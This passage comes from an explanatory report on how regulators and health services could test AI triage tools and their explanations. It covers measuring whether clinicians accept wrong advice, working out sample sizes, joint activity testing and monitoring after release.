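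But the acceptance rate isn't enough by itself. Suppose tool A is wrong for two patients in every 100 and nurses accept 80% of its wrong advice. Tool B is wrong for 15 and nurses accept 30%. Nurses would follow wrong advice for about 1.6 patients per 100 with tool A and 4.5 with tool B, so a rule that capped only the acceptance rate could ban the safer tool. The regulator would need the tool's error rate as well as the acceptance rate, the harm from each kind of error, and a comparison with nurses working unaided.

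FDA has begun to consider something similar for generative AI, which includes language models. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2026), sets no policy. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), it proposes testing the finished product for sending patients to too much or too little care, for resistance to false reassurance (false reassurance is the fault that the Mount Sinai researchers found in ChatGPT Health) and for automation bias. Depending on the risk, a company might then have to test the product with actors playing patients, or in a clinical study.

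Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA hasn't said how much evidence each level of risk would require. FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This might work in a busy emergency department, which sees enough patients to reveal a pattern of errors within months. It is poorly suited to mass-casualty tools, because disasters are rare and often nobody records which category each casualty should have had. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

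For choices like the helicopter decision, where counting wrong advice won't work, a regulator could require the system to show which priority decided the recommendation and who chose that priority. It could also require the company to test whether medics understand this from the screen.

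## Testing the explanation with clinicians before use

A hospital or ambulance service can test a triage tool's explanations on its own staff without waiting for a regulator to require it. The test should measure how the explanations change clinicians' decisions when the tool's advice is right and when it is wrong. Testing responses to wrong advice takes most of the effort, because clinicians have to make many decisions before there is enough data to judge how they respond to errors.

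### The procedure

Suppose an ambulance service is considering the five-second display for the man with the stab wound. It wants to know whether paramedics do better with "Stab wound below left ribs. Pulse rising." than with "RED" alone.

1. State the decision and who makes it. "Paramedics choose a colour for each casualty within 25 seconds" is specific enough to test, but "clinicians use the tool" isn't. The service should also decide now how much worse undertriage is than overtriage, and publish its plan, as Sivaraman and colleagues did for their 2026 sepsis trial. Anyone can then see if the service later switches to a more flattering measure.
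2. Collect wrong advice that the system really produces, by running it silently on real cases and recording what it would have recommended. Invented errors can be too easy to spot. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, "unsafe" advice meant extreme overdosing or underdosing. Doctors said they would stop 83% of it, compared with 29% of the safe advice, and the researchers accept that milder errors might have got past more of them.
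3. Settle the right answers before anyone sees the advice, as the expert panel in the sepsis trial did. Researchers can also try the cases on other doctors first, as in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, where the pilot showed 93% agreement with the researchers' ratings of the advice as safe or unsafe.
4. Record the paramedic's own answer, show the advice, then record the final answer. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 did this.
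5. Randomise the explanation separately from the advice, so that each recommendation, right or wrong, appears with the explanation for some paramedics and without it for others. If the service compared an old system without explanations to a better one with them, it couldn't tell which change had helped.
6. Report RAIR, RSR, decision time and harm-weighted error for each version of the display. Harm-weighted error multiplies each wrong final decision by its harm. If undertriage counts three times as much as overtriage, four undertriaged casualties and five overtriaged ones score 17.
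7. Repeat the test under realistic load.
8. Keep measuring after release.

Asking for an answer first may change the behaviour the service wants to measure. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* notes that people in the skin-image experiments relied on the AI more when they saw explanations first. If the real product shows its advice immediately, a test that asks for an answer first could make it look safer than it is. The service can check this by adding a group that sees the advice immediately. It can't calculate RAIR or RSR for that group, but it can compare the group's final answers with the other groups' answers, separately for right and wrong advice.

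### How many clinicians the test needs

RSR counts only the cases where the clinician was right at first and the AI was wrong, so most decisions in a test can't be used to measure resistance to wrong advice.

Suppose paramedics keep their right answer in 65% of those cases without the explanation, close to the 64.6% that Chanda and colleagues found for CORA's users overall. The service wants to know if the explanation lowers this to 50%. It accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The number of informative decisions it needs in each arm (with and without the explanation) is:

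n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.65 and p₂ is 0.50. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% risk and the 80% chance. This gives 7.84 × 0.4775 ÷ 0.0225, or about 167.

If the paramedic is right and the AI wrong in 10% of cases, each arm needs about 1,670 decisions to yield 167 informative ones. If each paramedic makes 16 decisions, that means about 104 paramedics per arm, or 208 in total. The number depends heavily on the size of the fall.

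| Fall in RSR | Informative decisions per arm | All decisions per arm | Clinicians per arm, 16 decisions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% to 40% | 59 | 590 | 37 |
| 65% to 50% | 167 | 1,670 | 104 |
| 65% to 55% | 373 | 3,730 | 233 |
| 65% to 60% | 1,468 | 14,680 | 918 |

Earlier experiments don't help much in choosing a row, because the plausible falls in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* span almost the whole table. The service should use the row for the smallest fall that would stop it from buying the display.

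The 10% is also an assumption. It fits Küper and colleagues' study, where dermatologists were right and the AI wrong in about 11% of decisions, but the CORA study had only 48 such decisions, or 6.5%. At that rate, the service would need about 160 paramedics per arm. A study with 24 informative decisions in each arm could reliably detect only a fall of about 37 percentage points or more.

These figures treat every decision as independent, but a paramedic who gives in once is more likely to give in again. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + kρ, where ρ measures how alike one person's answers are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (identical). For any informative decision, k is the average number of other informative decisions by the same paramedic. Each paramedic makes 15 other decisions, each with a 10% chance of being informative, so k is 1.5. Sivaraman and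 colleagues planned for values of ρ between 0.1 and 0.4, which would raise the number of paramedics from 104 to between 120 and 170.

Showing each paramedic some cases with the explanation and some without would reduce this problem, since she would be compared with herself. But she might learn from the explanations to check for a second wound, then also check in the cases without an explanation, which would make the explanations look less useful than they are.

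Answers to the same case also resemble each other, because one plausible error can fool nearly everyone. The sepsis trial adjusted for this, but it had only six cases, and no adjustment can show how doctors would respond to kinds of error those cases didn't include. The service should therefore test many different errors rather than show the same few to more people.

### Adding more wrong advice

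The service could run a smaller test by increasing the share of cases in which the AI's advice is wrong. Suppose paramedics are initially right in 75% of those cases. If the AI is wrong in about 13% of all cases, 10% of decisions are informative. If the service raises the share of wrong advice to 40%, then 30% are informative, and the test needs only about 557 decisions per arm, or 35 paramedics.

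The reduction is smaller than it looks, because each paramedic now makes more of the informative decisions, and decisions by the same paramedic resemble each other. With the same values of ρ, the number of paramedics needed rises from 35 to between 50 and 100, still well below 120 to 170.

Extra wrong advice also distorts the average result. In this invented example, undertriage again counts three times as much as overtriage:

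| | Harm per 100 decisions without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When the advice is right | 30 | 24 |
| When the advice is wrong | 90 | 120 |
| Average if 40% of the advice is wrong | 54 | 62.4 |
| Average if 13.3% of the advice is wrong | 38 | 36.8 |

The explanation does net harm in the test but has a slight net benefit at the system's real error rate. The service can correct for this difference by reweighting the test results to the real rate. In this example, the explanation helps overall only if less than about 17% of the advice is wrong.

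Reweighting can't correct for a change in the paramedics' behaviour. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) cites earlier studies in which people who saw an algorithm make early mistakes relied on it too little afterwards. Paramedics who find that 40% of the advice is wrong will probably become suspicious, and may reject errors they would accept from a system that is usually right. The test would then overstate RSR and understate RAIR.

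The intensive-care simulation partly dealt with this by giving each doctor safe advice in four of the six cases, including the first. A better check is to show a smaller group advice that is wrong as often as the system is in real use. If that group keeps clearly fewer of its right answers than the larger group, the larger test's result is too optimistic.

### Joint activity testing

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University have developed a method called joint activity testing, which measures how people perform as an AI's output goes from good to mediocre to poor. They published their largest study in *npj Digital Medicine* and describe it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient.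 Participants did well if they were more concerned about patients who later needed emergency care than about those who didn't.

Participants saw each patient's vital signs and test results in one of four versions: without AI, with a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, with annotations highlighting relevant data, or with both. This design separates the explanation from the advice, as step 5 requires.

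Participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. For example, if participants without AI rated their concern at an average of 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, the difference would be three points. A 60% improvement would widen that difference to 4.8 points, and a 100% loss would remove it. A 120% loss would reverse it, so participants would be more concerned about the other patients than about the emergencies.

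Adding the annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, and the annotations alone had an effect similar to the prediction's but weaker. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), when the prediction was wrong, performance collapsed even if the highlighted data didn't support it. Rayo's explanation is that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". A large red triage tag could have the same effect on the seven words beside it, so the service could test a version that shows the wound and the pulse before the colour.

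The study is limited as evidence about triage because most participants were undergraduates, there were too few licensed nurses to say much about them separately, and nobody had to treat a patient. It also compared ratings between versions rather than each person's answers before and after advice, so its percentages can't be converted into RAIR and RSR.

Its main contribution is to treat wrong advice as a matter of degree. A paramedic may catch the error when a system tags a dying man green but miss it when the system tags him yellow. The service could sort the real errors it has collected into mild, moderate and severe, and report the results for each group. It should then multiply the harm in each group by how often such errors occur. Morey, Rayo and Woods rightly warn that an average can hide a rare disaster, but the worst result alone doesn't show how often paramedics would face it.

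### Time pressure and missing feedback

A simulation can have a realistic setting without reproducing the time pressure of triage. For the intensive-care simulation, researchers built a ward with a mannequin, a monitor, paper charts and an experimenter playing the nurse. The 38 doctors could examine the patient and ask questions, but they had no time pressure and took roughly seven minutes per case. Like the sepsis trial, the simulation can't show what a paramedic would do in 25 seconds.

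The ambulance service could first test the displays in calm conditions and drop any that fail. It could then repeat the test with the remaining displays in a drill with several casualties at once, radio traffic and a time limit. If RSR is acceptable in calm conditions but falls in the drill, using the explanation probably takes paramedics more time than the job allows.

Eye tracking can show whether clinicians look at the explanation. In the simulation, doctors looked 37% more often at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but no more often at the explanations that came with them. The equipment gave usable data for only half of the doctors, so a service using eye tracking should recruit extra participants.

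Triage staff also rarely learn whether they were right, since a patient sent home who gets worse may go to another hospital. Most experiments don't vary the feedback participants receive, but *Trust Calibration and Patient Decision in AI-Supported Infectious Disease Triage* (Yang and Malliaris, 2026) describes a quasi-field experiment under way that does. Participants accept or reject AI triage recommendations in clinically realistic scenarios, and the researchers vary whether the system is correct and how clear the feedback is. The abstract gives no results and doesn't specify whether the participants are clinicians. Unless the researchers also record participants' answers before showing them the AI's recommendation, they won't be able to calculate RAIR or RSR.

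### Testing decisions that divide experts

For the helicopter decision, the tester first has to find out which scenarios divide experts. A single panel could share the habits of one hospital or profession, so the service could recruit three panels of five, made up of trauma surgeons, emergency nurses and combat medics. Each member would choose between two casualties in each of 60 scenarios, without discussion or seeing the system's choice.

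The service can treat a scenario as settled if at least four members of each of the three panels make the same choice. Random choices would meet that rule in only about 1.3% of scenarios, or fewer than one of the 60. Matching majorities are too weak a test, because panels choosing at random would have the same majority in a quarter of the scenarios. The service can use RAIR and RSR for the settled scenarios, though experts can still agree on a mistake. For the others, it can measure whether medics understand which priority decided the recommendation.

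The service also needs to test whether the system uses reasons that the law or medical ethics forbids. It can present the same two casualties twice, swapping only their nationality, their unit or who caused the crash, and check that the system's choice stays the same. This test needs no clinicians, so the service can run hundreds of pairs. It needs that many because a system that passes all of 40 pairs could plausibly still fail about 7% of the time. Passing about 300 would lower that rate to 1%.

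Medics need a similar test, because they may have to catch a forbidden reason that the service has missed. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* varies how AI advisers' decisions and reasoning match people's own, and a triage test could do the same. Some recommendations would match the medic's choice and others wouldn't, and each would come with either a medical reason or a forbidden one, such as "same unit as you". Medics should be able to object to the reason without rejecting the recommendation. If they object only when they dislike the recommendation, the explanation gives no protection when they agree with the recommendation.

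If the system copies a practitioner's decision profile, the service should measure the profile again a few weeks later. Suppose a surgeon favours the better chance of survival in 80% of comparable scenarios. With 40 scenarios in each session, her two scores could easily differ by 17 percentage points through chance alone. Reducing that difference to 10 points would take about 123 scenarios per session.

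It is more useful to count how many recommendations would change. If the system would send a different casualty first under the two profiles in six of 50 test cases, then 12% of its choices in the test depend on the day the surgeon answered the questions. The service should hand those cases back to a person. The surgeon's own consistency also helps in judging the alignment score. If she repeats only 85% of her choices, a system that matches 84% of them is about as close to her choices as her own repeat answers are.

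### How a poor test shows in the data

A buyer can often recognise a weak test from the vendor's results.

| Failure | What the data show |
|---|---|
| Untrained participants | First answers are little better than guesses, so there are few cases in which the person was right and the AI wrong |
| Trust ratings in place of behaviour | There are questionnaire scores but no answers from before the advice, so nobody can calculate RAIR or RSR |
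| No wrong advice | Accuracy rises whenever agreement rises, and RSR has no cases |
| Only obvious errors | Participants reject nearly all wrong advice, with or without the explanation |
| No time pressure | Decisions take minutes when the job allows seconds |

Testing an explanation on untrained participants can make it look better than it is, because they make many mistakes it could correct and give few right answers it could change to wrong ones. Clinicians are expensive and hard to recruit, so it is reasonable to use students or lay people to check for a confusing layout, but the final test needs clinicians who do triage.

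A log of which explanations each paramedic opened would be more informative than a questionnaire, and software can collect it automatically. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's stated reliance on the AI accounted for only about 7% of the variation in how often they used its explanations.

A simulated AI can be acceptable in these tests because it lets a researcher control exactly when the advice is wrong. Seven of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used one. But a buyer can learn little from the results about a product that makes different errors, so a vendor should show that the simulated errors match the system's real ones.

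### Monitoring after release

A test that lasts an afternoon can't show what happens after months of use. Paramedics may learn which of the AI's reasons to distrust, or they may stop reading them. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, and only 51 dealt with the effects of repeated exposure.

Wang and Baiocchi separate four effects of algorithmic assistance, and their definitions also work for an explanation. Suppose that, after three months, nurses make 80% of decisions correctly if they have never had the explanation, 84% if they are seeing it for the first time, and 79% if they have had it throughout.

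- The immediate effect is 84 − 80, a gain of four points.
- The habituation effect is 79 − 84, a loss of five points.
- The global effect is the sum of these two, a loss of one point.
- The skilling effect is what remains when the hospital takes the explanation away. If nurses who have had it for three months then get 76% right, they have lost four points compared with nurses who never had it.

A short test would have found only the gain of four points. To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the assistance throughout, withholding it from others, and having the rest start or stop at staggered times. With 12 monthly periods, this creates 24 schedules, so a department would need at least 24 nurses and preferably many more. They also show that randomising each decision separately can bias the result when people's habits change, because everyone gets a mixture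 of the two conditions. A small service may have to settle for comparing staff who always have the explanation with staff who never do, which can't separate the immediate effect from habituation. The system has to stay the same during either kind of trial, so a major update means testing again.

In everyday use, a hospital could ask nurses for their own answer before showing them the AI's in a random tenth of cases, then have experts review the cases where the two disagreed. A department with 200 arrivals a day would record 20 answers daily. If the nurse is right and the AI wrong in 5% of them, the department gets one informative case a day and needs five and a half months to collect 167. That is fast enough to detect gradual overreliance but much too slow to detect a sudden fault, so reviewers should also examine every serious undertriage as it happens.

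*NAIL-G*, a framework for nurses' use of AI, suggests simpler indicators, including the share of recommendations that nurses have verified independently, the number of AI-related incidents and near misses each quarter, and the time taken to deal with them. Hospitals should interpret these cautiously, because a nurse can tick a box without checking anything, and a rise in reported near misses may mean that staff have become better at noticing them.

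An ambulance service might use its mass-casualty tool once in five years, so it can't rely on monitoring real events. It could add a few known errors to the tool's advice in each regular drill and track how many its paramedics catch, as long as it tells them afterwards which advice was wrong.
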